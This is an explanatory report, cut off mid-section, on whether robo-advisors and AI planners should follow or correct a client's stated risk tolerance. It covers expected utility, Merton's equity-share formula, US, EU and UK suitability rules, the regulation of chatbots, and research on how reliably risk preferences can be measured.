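# Should Robo-Advisors and AI Planners Preserve or Correct a User's Risk Tolerance?

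## Risk tolerance, risk capacity and the portfolio an advisor recommends

Anyone who invests savings has to decide how much to hold in stocks, which have historically returned more than bank deposits or government bonds but can lose a third of their value in a bad year. Automated financial advisors now make or shape that decision for many people, based largely on how much risk clients say they are willing to take. If a client's answer looks too timid or too reckless, the advisor can build the portfolio on it anyway or try to correct it, a choice human advisors have long faced.

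### Robo-advisors and AI planners

Robo-advisors are the older kind of automated advisor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisors, defines them in *Robo-Adviser*. The client fills in an online questionnaire about goals, investment horizon, income, other assets and risk tolerance, and the service uses the answers to create and manage a portfolio. Fixed rules link answers to portfolios, so two clients who give the same answers get the same mix of funds.

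An AI planner is a language model that gives personal financial advice in conversation. Some planners are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting some US subscribers connect their bank and brokerage accounts to it. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month bring money questions to the chatbot, and adds that ChatGPT does not replace professional advice. Other planners are specialized. Cohen's *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away* (2026) reports that a Chicago investing platform launched M1 Advisor in October 2026 through an SEC-registered affiliate, and that it runs on models from outside suppliers and has no human advisors. M1 Advisor cannot place trades, so clients carry out its recommendations themselves. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not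 regulate general-purpose tools, but its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026) notes that a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit.

Robo-advisors and AI planners leave different tasks to the client. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, ranks systems by the role that remains for the human. A typical robo-advisor is near the far end, where software acts continuously within agreed limits and the human watches the results. M1 Advisor is nearer the middle, where the software recommends and the human decides. They also start from different information. A robo-advisor always asks about risk, whereas an AI planner may have only what the client chose to type, which can cover salary, debts and school fees without mentioning risk. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) stress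 in *AI Financial Advice* that an AI planner's advice depends on what people ask and how they describe themselves.

About half of adults in the US and the UK have asked AI about money, on the broadest measures. In JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*, a July 2025 survey of 4,000 Americans, 51% had used an AI tool for "financial advice or information" in the previous three months. The figure was 40% in a newer JD Power poll, featured in August 2026 in WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* In the UK, TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* (2025) reports Lloyds Banking Group's estimate of 56% over a year, and STRAT7's *How AI is changing financial customer behaviour* (2026) reports 55% for April 2026.

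Narrower questions produce much lower figures. Also in April 2026, the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) asked 5,026 UK consumers whether they currently use an AI tool to help with tasks such as budgeting or reviewing investments, and 16% did. Both surveys date from the same month, so the gap must come from wording or sampling, not growth. American figures vary just as widely. Walster and Waters, in *The Early Adopters*, report that 7% of Americans had used a chatbot for financial advice in 2025, up from 3% a year earlier. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports a Gallup figure of 18%, but only among people who had sought financial guidance in the past year, or about 14% of all adults. Gallup drew its sample from a probability-based panel (The Commercial Record, *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It*, 2026), which guards against over-counting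 heavy internet users.

So the "half" probably means the share who have asked a chatbot some question about money. Fewer invest based on the answer. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) reports that 5% of US adults had made a specific investment based on what they learned from AI. Still, even the FCA's low UK figure of 16% looks substantial compared with the share who use traditional financial advice, which Mills puts at 9%. About six in ten of that 16%, or roughly one UK consumer in ten, ask AI to suggest what they should do.

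### Tolerance, capacity and perception

Before recommending a portfolio, an advisor needs a description of the client that the industry calls a risk profile. Mueller, Resnik and Saunders (2021), in *Risk Preferences of Investors*, treat risk tolerance as the foundation of this profile, and observe that practitioners have not agreed on what else belongs in it or how to weight the parts. Everyday talk about being "comfortable with risk" mixes together at least three of those parts.

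Risk tolerance is how much investment risk a person is willing to take. Suppose two sisters have the same pay, savings and accurate understanding of a stock fund, but only one would accept a real chance of losing a quarter of her money for better growth prospects. They differ only in risk tolerance. Stated risk tolerance is a person's own answer when asked how much risk they are willing to take.

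Risk capacity is how much loss a person can afford, given their age, income, wealth and when they need the money. A couple who will pay a house deposit in six months have little capacity, however calm they feel about markets, because a 20% fall would leave them unable to buy the house. If the purchase were ten years away, their capacity would be higher even though their temperament was the same.

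Risk perception is how risky a person believes an investment to be, and the belief can be false. One company's shares usually swing more in price than a broad fund and can become worthless. An employee might still keep all her savings in her employer's shares because she knows the company, and think a fund of 500 companies is riskier. Good information might lead her to sell the shares without changing her willingness to take risk.

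A client who refuses to hold stocks might lose sleep if his investments fell, need the money next spring, or believe that stock funds regularly go to zero. Advisors in most rich countries have a legal duty of suitability, which requires recommendations to fit the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk, so they have to ask about all three. The answers are also noisy, and the same person may reply differently a few months later.

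### Expected utility and risk aversion

Economists usually describe risk tolerance with expected utility theory. Utility is a number that represents how much an outcome is worth to a person. The value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

People are cautious about risk because an extra dollar matters less the more money they have. Going from $50,000 to $75,000 changes most people's lives more than going from $75,000 to $100,000. Someone who values money this way will prefer a sure $75,000 to a coin flip between $50,000 and $100,000, although the flip also pays $75,000 on average. This preference is called risk aversion, and the risk aversion coefficient, γ (gamma), measures its strength. The formula finance most often uses for the utility of wealth *W* is *W*^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), which equals −1/*W* when γ = 2. The average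 of 1/50,000 and 1/100,000 is 1/66,667, so a person with γ = 2 would accept a sure $66,667 instead of the coin flip, but nothing less. At γ = 10, that amount falls to about $54,000, only about $4,000 more than the worse outcome of the flip.

Some philosophers treat attitudes to risk as separate from utility. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a popular new restaurant at more than twice a mediocre one and expect a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant even though the gamble has the higher expected value. Economists usually reply that Kate's utilities have been measured wrongly and should already include her preference for a sure thing. Clatterbuck and colleagues know this reply but do not favor it.

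Some experimental evidence supports them, from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Offered a certain $1 million, most people turn down a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But offered an 11% chance of $1 million, most would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million. Both choices involve swapping an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money can justify refusing the swap in the first case and accepting it in the second. A single γ is therefore a simplification of how people choose. People in finance still use it because it lets them turn an attitude to risk into a portfolio with a one-line formula.

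### From risk aversion to an equity share

The equity share is the percentage of a client's financial assets in stocks and stock funds. The standard formula, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969, is:

**equity share = (expected return of stocks − safe rate) ÷ (γ × variance of stock returns)**

The safe rate is the return on a riskless asset, such as a short-term government bond. Volatility is the typical size of the yearly swings in stock returns, and variance is volatility squared.

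The formula balances the extra return from stocks against the client's discomfort with risk. Putting a share *w* of the portfolio in stocks raises its expected return by *w* times the extra return that stocks offer, and makes its variance *w*² times the variance of stocks. For a client with coefficient γ, that variance is as unwelcome as losing about half of γ × *w*² × the variance of stocks in expected return. The gain grows in proportion to *w* but the discomfort grows with *w*², so each additional dollar in stocks benefits the client less than the one before. The client should stop when one more dollar would add as much discomfort as gain. This happens when the extra return equals γ × *w* × the variance of stocks, and solving for *w* gives the formula.

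If equities have an extra return of 5% a year and a volatility of 18%, their variance is 0.18² = 0.0324. For γ = 2, the equity share is then 0.05 ÷ (2 × 0.0324), or 77%, and doubling γ halves it.

| γ | Sure sum worth as much as a coin flip between $50,000 and $100,000 | Equity share | Portfolio loss if stocks fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $66,700 | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | $60,600 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | $54,000 | 15% | 6% |

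A false belief about stocks can look like a high γ. By the same formula, a client with γ = 4 who wrongly thinks stock volatility is 30% will want 14% in stocks, almost exactly what a well-informed client with γ = 10 would choose. An advisor who sees only the choice cannot tell a mistake about stocks from a strong dislike of risk, but the two cases seem to call for different treatment.

The formula also simplifies a good deal. It assumes:

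- one safe asset and one risky one, with a known average return and variance that never change;
- no sudden crashes, and no taxes or costs when the client adjusts the portfolio;
- a γ that stays the same whether the client is rich or poor;
- no salary, pension or house.

Under these assumptions the investment horizon doesn't matter, and someone with three years to go should hold the same share in stocks as someone with thirty. This seems odd to most people, largely because the assumptions leave out salary. Steady future pay is rather like a large holding of safe bonds, so a young worker can put more of their savings in stocks and still have a cautious position overall. Fuller models, including the one Choukhmane and colleagues use, add uncertain pay, unemployment, taxes and mortality, and in these models the recommended share in stocks generally falls with age.

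### Two clients and three courses

Two hypothetical clients show how a person's risk tolerance can conflict with their risk capacity. The cautious saver is 35, with a secure salary, $60,000 saved and 30 years until retirement, but answers a question about risk with "not willing to take any financial risks". The bold near-retiree is 62 and will depend on their savings within three years, but answers "substantial risks".

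Read literally, the cautious saver's answer means holding no stocks. No finite γ produces that result as long as stocks are expected to beat the safe rate; even γ = 10 puts about 15% of the $60,000, or $9,000, into stocks. The gap widens when the salary is counted. If future pay is worth $300,000 today and is as safe as a bond, total wealth is $360,000, and 15% of that is $54,000, nearly all of the savings. No job is quite that safe, so the calculation overstates how much the client could put in stocks, but it does show that the client's capacity for risk far exceeds the stated tolerance. At a safe rate of 1% above inflation, $60,000 grows to about $81,000 in 30 years. With 39% in stocks, it would grow to about $143,000 on average, though this isn't guaranteed.

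The bold near-retiree has the opposite mismatch. No agreed method converts "substantial risks" to a number, but γ = 2 is a reasonable reading, and it gives a 77% allocation to stocks. If the stock market then fell 40%, this client would lose 31% of the money they are about to live on and have little future pay to make up the loss.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for AI systems that act on someone's behalf. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude to risk, whereas an "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that its developers set or tightly limit to get good outcomes. Financial advisors have a similar choice, plus a third option. They can follow the client's stated risk tolerance, basing the portfolio on it within the limits that risk capacity sets. They can correct it, basing the portfolio instead on the attitude to risk they judge the client has, or should have, where that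 differs from the stated one. Or they can aim for neutrality and try to elicit the client's attitude and apply it without pushing it in either direction.

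## What suitability rules require when willingness and circumstances disagree

Regulated advisors in the US, the EU and the UK must consider a client's circumstances as well as their willingness to take risk, so they can't choose freely among the three courses. When circumstances and willingness point to different portfolios, the law usually favors the safer one. An advisor can therefore correct the bold near-retiree fairly easily, but correcting the cautious saver is much harder because it means recommending more risk than the client has agreed to.

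### The rules and whom they bind

American law treats brokers and investment advisors differently. Brokers arrange trades and often recommend them, and they answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC supervises. Investment advisors charge for the advice itself and are fiduciaries, so they must act in the client's best interest. Most robo-advisors are investment advisors.

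| Rules | Whom they bind | Basic standard |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | US brokers, where Regulation Best Interest does not apply | A reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation suits the client |
| Regulation Best Interest (2019) | US brokers who make recommendations to retail clients | The client's best interest, given the client's profile and the risks, rewards and costs |
| Investment Advisers Act (1940) | US investment advisors, including most robo-advisors | Fiduciary duties of care and loyalty |
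| MiFID II (in force since 2018) | EU firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios | A fit with the client's objectives, finances and knowledge |
| FCA suitability rules and Consumer Duty (2023) | UK firms that the FCA authorizes | The same three-part fit, plus good outcomes for retail customers |

FINRA wrote its guidance on risk tolerance for Rule 2111, which it notes does not cover recommendations subject to Regulation Best Interest. The guidance still matters because both rules require brokers to consider nearly the same facts about a client.

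The most detailed official account of suitability in the EU is *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. In May 2023, the European Commission proposed a wider reform, the Retail Investment Strategy, which would add the client's need for diversification to the suitability test. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, but firms will have a transition period before they must apply the new rules, so the MiFID II test still governs their advice.

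The UK kept that test when it left the EU. Its fullest guidance on risk dates from 2011, when the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, published *Assessing suitability* as a consultation draft. The FSA made only minor wording changes in the final version, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*. Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has also required UK firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to help them pursue their financial objectives.

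### Asking about willingness and capacity

European and British firms have to treat willingness and capacity separately. Under MiFID II, risk tolerance is part of the client's investment objectives and the ability to bear losses is part of the client's financial situation, and a recommendation has to fit both. The FCA's current guidance page, *Assessing suitability*, confirms that UK firms must obtain a client's attitude to risk and "capacity for loss". The FSA told firms to take account of any loss that would materially harm the client's standard of living. Most of the advisors it reviewed considered attitude to risk, but many gave too little weight to capacity.

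FINRA uses "risk tolerance" as an umbrella term for "risk willingness" and "risk capacity". In its 2016 report on digital advice, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), FINRA told brokers that they must assess both. So a broker who records only how comfortable a client is with risk has not done enough, even if the form labels that answer "risk tolerance". FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires brokers to use reasonable diligence to obtain and analyze every factor in the client's profile, including age, finances, time horizon and need for ready cash. They can leave one out only if they document a specific reason for thinking it irrelevant.

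US investment advisors have more latitude. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff told robo-advisors to make a reasonable determination that their advice suits the client's financial situation and objectives. The staff did not require specific questions. They had seen some services build a portfolio from age, income and goals, while others also asked about risk tolerance, and they listed factors a firm "may wish to consider" when judging its own questionnaire.

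ESMA's guidance goes furthest on how to ask about risk tolerance. It tells firms to avoid self-assessment, so an EU firm should not ask whether a client "feels comfortable with taking risk". The firm should ask what loss the client would accept over a given period, perhaps using graphs or concrete figures, and take the client's risk perception into account. Both example clients gave self-assessments of the kind ESMA tells firms to avoid. A person who refuses "any financial risks" might still accept a 10% loss in one year out of ten. If that were true of the saver, a firm following ESMA's guidance would not have recorded the saver as wanting no stocks at all.

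### Contradictory answers

A client's willingness and capacity to take risk can differ without contradiction. The near-retiree may sincerely want substantial risk but be unable to absorb the losses. A client who wants no chance of loss but expects to double her money in five years has incompatible goals, because no honest advisor can offer her both.

Regulators in all three places want firms to work with the client to resolve contradictions in the client's information. FINRA suggests that a purely digital service point out the conflict and ask further questions. SEC staff suggest that the software alert the client or flag the answers for someone at the firm to review. ESMA tells firms to consider the client's information as a whole and contact the client about any material inconsistency. Its examples include a client with little knowledge and an aggressive attitude to risk, and a client with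 a prudent risk profile and ambitious goals.

Some firms that FINRA examined skipped this step and used a formula. Some of these firms averaged the conflicting answers, which FINRA calls a poor practice because the client may end up with more risk than they can tolerate. Others used the more conservative answer. FINRA considers this better, though it concedes in the 2016 report that the portfolio may not reflect the risk the client wants.

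That ranking makes sense when one of the answers is a slip or a misunderstanding, because the average of a right answer and a wrong one is still wrong. It makes less sense when both answers are noisy measures of the same attitude, as they often are, because averaging then reduces the error, while taking the lower answer adds a bias. If each answer misses the client's true tolerance by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the lower of two answers will be 0.56σ too low on average, and the lowest of five will be 1.16σ too low. A firm that always uses the most cautious answer will therefore underestimate its clients' tolerance by more as it asks more questions.

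ESMA is similarly cautious with couples and other groups. If they cannot agree on whose circumstances or objectives should count, the firm should use the weakest financial situation and the most conservative objectives, or decline to advise them. ESMA also thinks averaging the clients' knowledge would probably breach the firm's duty to act in their best interests.

### A client who wants too much risk

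The bold near-retiree is legally the easier case. FINRA warns that "problems can arise when risk willingness exceeds risk capacity", and Rule 2111 bars a broker from recommending an investment without a reasonable basis to believe the client can financially meet the commitment. ESMA lists closeness to retirement among the facts that may change a client's finances or objectives. In the UK, a 31% loss would almost certainly count as having a material effect on the standard of living of someone about to live on the money. An advisor in the US, EU or UK would struggle to defend recommending 77% in stocks.

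Regulators don't provide a replacement number. One simple method is to cap the share in stocks at the largest loss the client can afford, divided by the worst fall in stocks the advisor wants to plan for. If the near-retiree could lose 10% of the savings and still cover planned spending, and the advisor plans for a 40% fall, the cap is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25% in stocks. Both inputs are matters of judgment. A client with a paid-off house and a good pension might be able to lose 20%, which would raise the cap to 50%.

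The law firm RPC argues in *What is suitability?* that the 2011 UK guidance may encourage paternalism, because clients apparently should not take greater risks than an advisor thinks they have the capacity for. RPC also complains that the FSA devoted 28 pages to only one part of a three-part test.

The objection has some force, but the limit applies to what the advisor recommends, and the client can still buy something else. Under the FCA's procedure for "insistent clients", who want to act against advice, the advisor must first give suitable advice, then explain the risks of the client's alternative and make clear that it goes against that advice. Many American robo-advisors let clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one. SEC staff suggest these services explain why another portfolio may fit better, and perhaps use a pop-up box to warn of a mismatch. The near-retiree could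 still end up with 77% in stocks, but only after a warning and without the advisor's endorsement.

### A client who wants too little risk

The cautious saver has the capacity for a large holding of stocks but has refused to hold any. EU law is the clearest in barring an advisor from recommending one anyway. ESMA reminds firms that they "shall not" recommend a product that does not meet the client's profile. The one exception is for sustainability preferences. A client who asked for green funds can relax that preference for a single recommendation, and the firm records the decision. Clients cannot waive their risk tolerance this way.

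British advisors are in much the same position. They must take account of the client's "preferences regarding risk taking", and the FSA treated a mismatch as a serious failing. It judged 366 client files unsuitable between March 2008 and September 2010, 199 of them because the investment did not match the client's attitude to risk. The FSA cautioned that its sample leaned toward riskier firms, so the proportion may not hold for the whole market. The total also doesn't separate portfolios that were too risky from those that were too safe.

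US law is slightly more flexible. Under Rule 2111, the importance of each factor can vary with the facts of the case, and nothing in its list of factors makes risk tolerance an absolute ceiling. A broker could argue that a 30-year horizon and a secure salary justify a small holding of stocks for a reluctant client. That argument would be uncomfortable to make after a crash, though, because FINRA itself objects to averaging on the grounds that it can push clients past their risk tolerance.

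Taken literally, the saver's answer leads to cash. The FSA wanted firms to identify clients who are "unwilling or unable to accept the risk of loss of capital", because cash deposits suit them best. Either condition is enough, so the saver, who could easily afford a loss, falls in the same group as someone who needs the money next month. A robo-advisor might not take the saver on at all. FINRA found one firm that used time horizon and risk tolerance to decide whether a person was too conservative to invest.

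An advisor who thinks the saver is making a mistake can still explain why and ask again. EU firms must ensure that clients adequately understand the relationship between risk and return, including the "necessarily low remuneration of risk free assets" and the effect of the time horizon. If the saver also hopes for a comfortable retirement, the combination looks like ESMA's example of a prudent profile with ambitious goals, and the firm has to raise the mismatch. The outcome may depend on whether the questionnaire asked about goals. If the saver then agrees to 39% in stocks, the advisor can recommend it, because the stated tolerance has changed.

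A firm could use the same conversation to talk clients into whatever it wants to sell. ESMA therefore tells firms to guard against inducing clients to update their profiles so that an unsuitable product appears suitable, "without there being a real modification in the client's situation". One warning sign is a profile that changed a few days before a recommended purchase. The more plausible reading of this guidance is that the firm should be able to show what the client misunderstood and why the new answer doesn't depend on a particular product. A stricter reading would also apply to the saver, whose salary, savings and horizon haven't changed, but it would be odd to require firms to teach clients about risk and then treat what the clients learned as suspect.

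### Too much risk and too little

None of the basic standards favors caution. A portfolio can be unsuitable because it is too safe, and ESMA notes that even advice not to buy something has to be suitable. At least on paper, the fiduciary duty and the Consumer Duty also apply to portfolios that are too safe as well as too risky, because a firm does little to support a client's financial objectives by recommending a portfolio that cannot reach them.

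The detailed guidance focuses more on clients taking too much risk than too little. Capacity limits how much risk a client can take, but no regulator sets a minimum for clients who could bear more. FINRA warns about clients whose willingness to take risk exceeds their capacity, but not about the reverse. When answers still conflict, the more cautious one applies. ESMA wants safeguards against clients overestimating their knowledge, but doesn't mention clients who underestimate it. The FSA did recognize that inflation can erode the value of cash, but it put the point in a footnote.

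There are decent reasons for this. A 62-year-old who loses a third of their savings has little time to recover, while a 35-year-old who holds too much cash can change course next year. Firms have also often earned more from complicated or risky products than from simple, safe ones, so regulators have focused on excessive risk, which a dishonest advisor was more likely to recommend than excessive caution.

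Firms can also have an incentive to make portfolios more cautious. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges about their robo-advisor, which kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab's affiliated bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The companies' analyses had shown that the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. But the SEC brought the case over misleading statements and undisclosed conflicts of interest, and did not argue that the portfolios were unsuitably cautious.

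The harm from excess caution is also harder to see. If the near-retiree loses 31%, the loss appears on a statement and the client can complain about it. The saver who stays in cash gives up about $62,000 over 30 years, on the average figures given earlier, but this won't appear on any statement. The saver would also have trouble proving the loss, since stocks might have done badly, and blaming the advisor, who did what the saver asked.

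In 2021 Britain's FCA set out to reduce by 20% the number of people who could benefit from investing but kept large sums in cash. Under newer "targeted support" rules, UK firms can suggest products to groups of consumers in similar circumstances, such as people with a lot of idle cash, without fully assessing each person. These measures make it easier to suggest investing to someone who has never considered it, but an advisor who has fully assessed a client and recorded a refusal still has to respect it.

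### Chatbots outside the rules

All of these duties apply only to regulated firms, and in the UK general-purpose chatbots fall outside regulation, partly because UK law regulates advice about particular investments. "Buy this fund" can count as regulated advice, but "someone your age should have 60% in stocks" is usually generic advice, which anyone may give. Advice on choosing between stocks and cash, the choice that matters most to both example clients, can therefore fall outside the rules even when a human gives it.

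The Mills Review, which the FCA published on July 6, 2026, called for the regulator to consider an urgent review of this boundary. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Jonathan Herbst, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, said Mills was asking whether the rules should change, not proposing an immediate crackdown on large technology companies.

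The FCA responded on October 19, 2026, in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. Rusu warned that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice was blurring, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA is building six of the review's seven recommendations into its existing work. Rusu also asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice. The FCA set no deadline and cannot compel these providers to comply, because they are outside its remit.

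Many users don't know whether they are protected. In a July 2026 FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In the FCA's larger April survey, only 40% of respondents correctly answered that someone who takes investment advice from a general-purpose tool would have no formal route to redress, EconoTimes reports. A disclaimer might correct the belief that this information is regulated, but it would not make the chatbot ask the near-retiree about pensions, or give the saver anyone to complain to.

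American law is less clear. The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It exempts publishers of genuine, general-interest financial publications, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court read this exemption to protect newsletters that give every reader the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that has seen a user's brokerage account gives personalized advice. But its provider may charge a flat subscription that also covers help with recipes and tax forms, and it is unsettled whether that makes the company an investment adviser. The question does not arise for M1 Advisor, because its registered affiliate owes clients the full fiduciary duty.

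In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed at the technology, which would have required brokers and investment advisors to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest whenever they used predictive analytics or similar tools to guide investors' behavior. Industry groups objected that its definition of these tools was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have applied only to registered brokers and advisors, so it would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot from an unregistered company.

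## How reliably a client's risk tolerance can be measured

Suitability rules require advisors to find out how much risk a client will accept, but mostly let firms choose the method. Researchers have tested the main methods by asking the same people twice and by asking them in several ways. Many people change their answers, and the results of different methods barely agree. A single answer still provides some information, and a short formula can be used to calculate how much weight to give it.

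### Four ways to ask

The quickest method is a single rating question. The Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF), the US Federal Reserve's study of household wealth, has asked people to choose one of four statements about the risk they would take when saving or investing. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) quotes the boldest, "Take substantial financial risks expecting to earn substantial returns", and the most cautious, "Not willing to take any financial risks". The two example clients chose these two statements. Other surveys ask people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10.

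Multi-item questionnaires combine the answers to several related questions. For one item in the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, a large psychological study in Switzerland and Germany, participants rated how likely they would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund.

Risk tolerance can also be estimated from the lotteries people choose instead of how they describe themselves. In the best-known version, published by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002, people make ten choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payout would switch to the riskier lottery at 50%, and a more cautious person would switch later, so the switching point gives a range for γ.

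Questions about income gambles involve larger stakes than the coin flips, but the stakes are still hypothetical. In the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a long-running survey of older Americans, respondents choose between two jobs. One guarantees their current family income for life, and the other offers a 50-50 chance of doubling it or cutting it by a third. Interviewers then make the possible cut larger or smaller, depending on the answer. Sahm (2007), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, converts the answers into risk aversion coefficients (γ) using the same utility formula as the earlier coin-flip figures. A person with γ = 2 would find the first pair of jobs equally attractive. Anyone who refuses to risk even a 10% cut has a γ above about 7.5, for which Merton's formula gives a stock share below about 20%.

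*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) points out that two investors with the same risk aversion will answer a rating question like the SCF's differently if one is more pessimistic about stocks, because the question doesn't state the odds. Gambles with stated odds avoid that problem but are harder to understand. About a third of the Italian bank clients in the paper's survey appeared to enjoy risk for its own sake when choosing between a sum of money and a lottery, though some of them had just described themselves as cautious.

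### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives consistent results. Researchers usually test this by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating their answers. This correlation is the retest reliability, ρ. At ρ = 1 the first answers predict the second perfectly, and at ρ = 0 they don't help at all. If nobody's attitude changes in between, ρ is also the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. The rest is noise, from inattention, mood or reading the question differently.

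A retest correlation compares people with one another, so it can miss a change they all share. If a crash made every client exactly one step more cautious, the correlation would still be 1.

A valid measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Shoe size, for example, can be measured very reliably, but it is not a valid measure of risk tolerance. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes convergent validity, or agreement between different measures of the same trait, from predictive validity, or how well a measure predicts behavior. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites common benchmarks of 0.8 for retest reliability and 0.5 for the correlation between two measures of the same thing. However, retests usually come one or two weeks apart, so a question repeated after months or years should score somewhat lower.

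### Asking the same person twice

The SCF interviewed its 2007 households again in 2009. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed the 3,712 households in which the same person answered the risk question both times, and found a correlation (ρ) of 0.47 between the two answers. About 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by at least two of the four levels. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some respondents may really have changed their minds.

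That explanation doesn't work for the Basel–Berlin study, which retested some participants after six months with no crash in between. Bakshi and colleagues compared 171 people's 0–10 financial risk ratings and found a correlation of ρ = 0.57 between the two tests. Of these people, 36% changed their rating by two points or more.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the newest large review. It combined data on 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 people, using a model that separates random error from gradual change. The estimated reliability was 0.61 for self-ratings across all areas of life, including health, sport and money. It was 0.25 for behavioral tasks, such as choices between lotteries, and 0.33 for tasks about investing.

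Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, suggest that self-ratings are more reliable than choices in tasks because people rate themselves by recalling many real episodes from their lives, whereas an unfamiliar task makes them work out a response on the spot. Many economists had expected choices with money at stake to be more reliable, because people can exaggerate their willingness to take risks in a self-rating without losing money. Raising the imagined stakes doesn't make people's answers consistent. Sahm found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between repeated answers to the income gambles, and nearly half of respondents switched category from one survey to the next.

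Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. Frey and colleagues used a statistical model to extract a general factor, a single score for what a large battery of measures had in common. Its six-month retest correlation was 0.85, but participants spent a whole day on the tests, which few people would do to open an investment account.

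### Agreement between methods

A client might answer each type of question consistently but look cautious on one type and bold on another. Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Self-ratings and behavioral tasks correlated at only 0.06 on average, and the tasks correlated with one another at 0.08. Ranking people by their average position across the tasks gave almost the same result as ranking them at random.

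Noise accounts for some of this, because two unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly even when they capture the same trait. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In this study the average retest correlation was 0.68 for self-ratings and 0.46 for tasks, so the correction raises the correlation between them from 0.06 to only about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap remained.

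In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at six behavioral methods, using data from the same 1,507 people. The methods gave different estimates of how cautious each person was and ranked people differently, partly because participants changed strategies between tasks. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference when someone asks for it, in which case the advisor has no settled attitude to discover. This seems convincing for the lottery tasks but less so for self-ratings. The general factor that Frey and colleagues found was stable and related to real activities such as smoking, though not to behavior in the tasks.

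The Basel–Berlin retest comes from the same study, so these results are not independent, but Bagaïni and colleagues found the same pattern in a much broader set of data. Overall, the average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between self-ratings and behavioral tasks it was 0.1 or less. A robo-advisor that replaced its rating question with a lottery would rank its clients in an order almost unrelated to the original one.

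An advisor probably cares most about which answer predicts how a client will invest. Sahm found that people who accepted riskier income gambles were more likely to own stocks, so Clatterbuck and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude from their review of elicitation methods that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones. Among the Italian bank clients, the simple rating was strongly related to whether they owned stocks or corporate bonds, while the lottery was a weaker predictor until Guiso and colleagues removed people whose two answers conflicted. Some of the rating's success may come from the beliefs that contaminate it. A person who thinks stocks are a bad bet will probably claim to dislike risk and also avoid stocks, so the rating will predict the portfolio because of that belief rather than the person's risk tolerance.

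### Noise and real change

A client's answer may change from one year to the next because the client's risk tolerance has changed. Guiso and colleagues asked 666 clients of the Italian bank the same questions in 2007 and again in June 2009. The share choosing "low return and no risk" rose from 16% to 43%. Most of the changes were toward caution, whereas random error would have moved answers in both directions.

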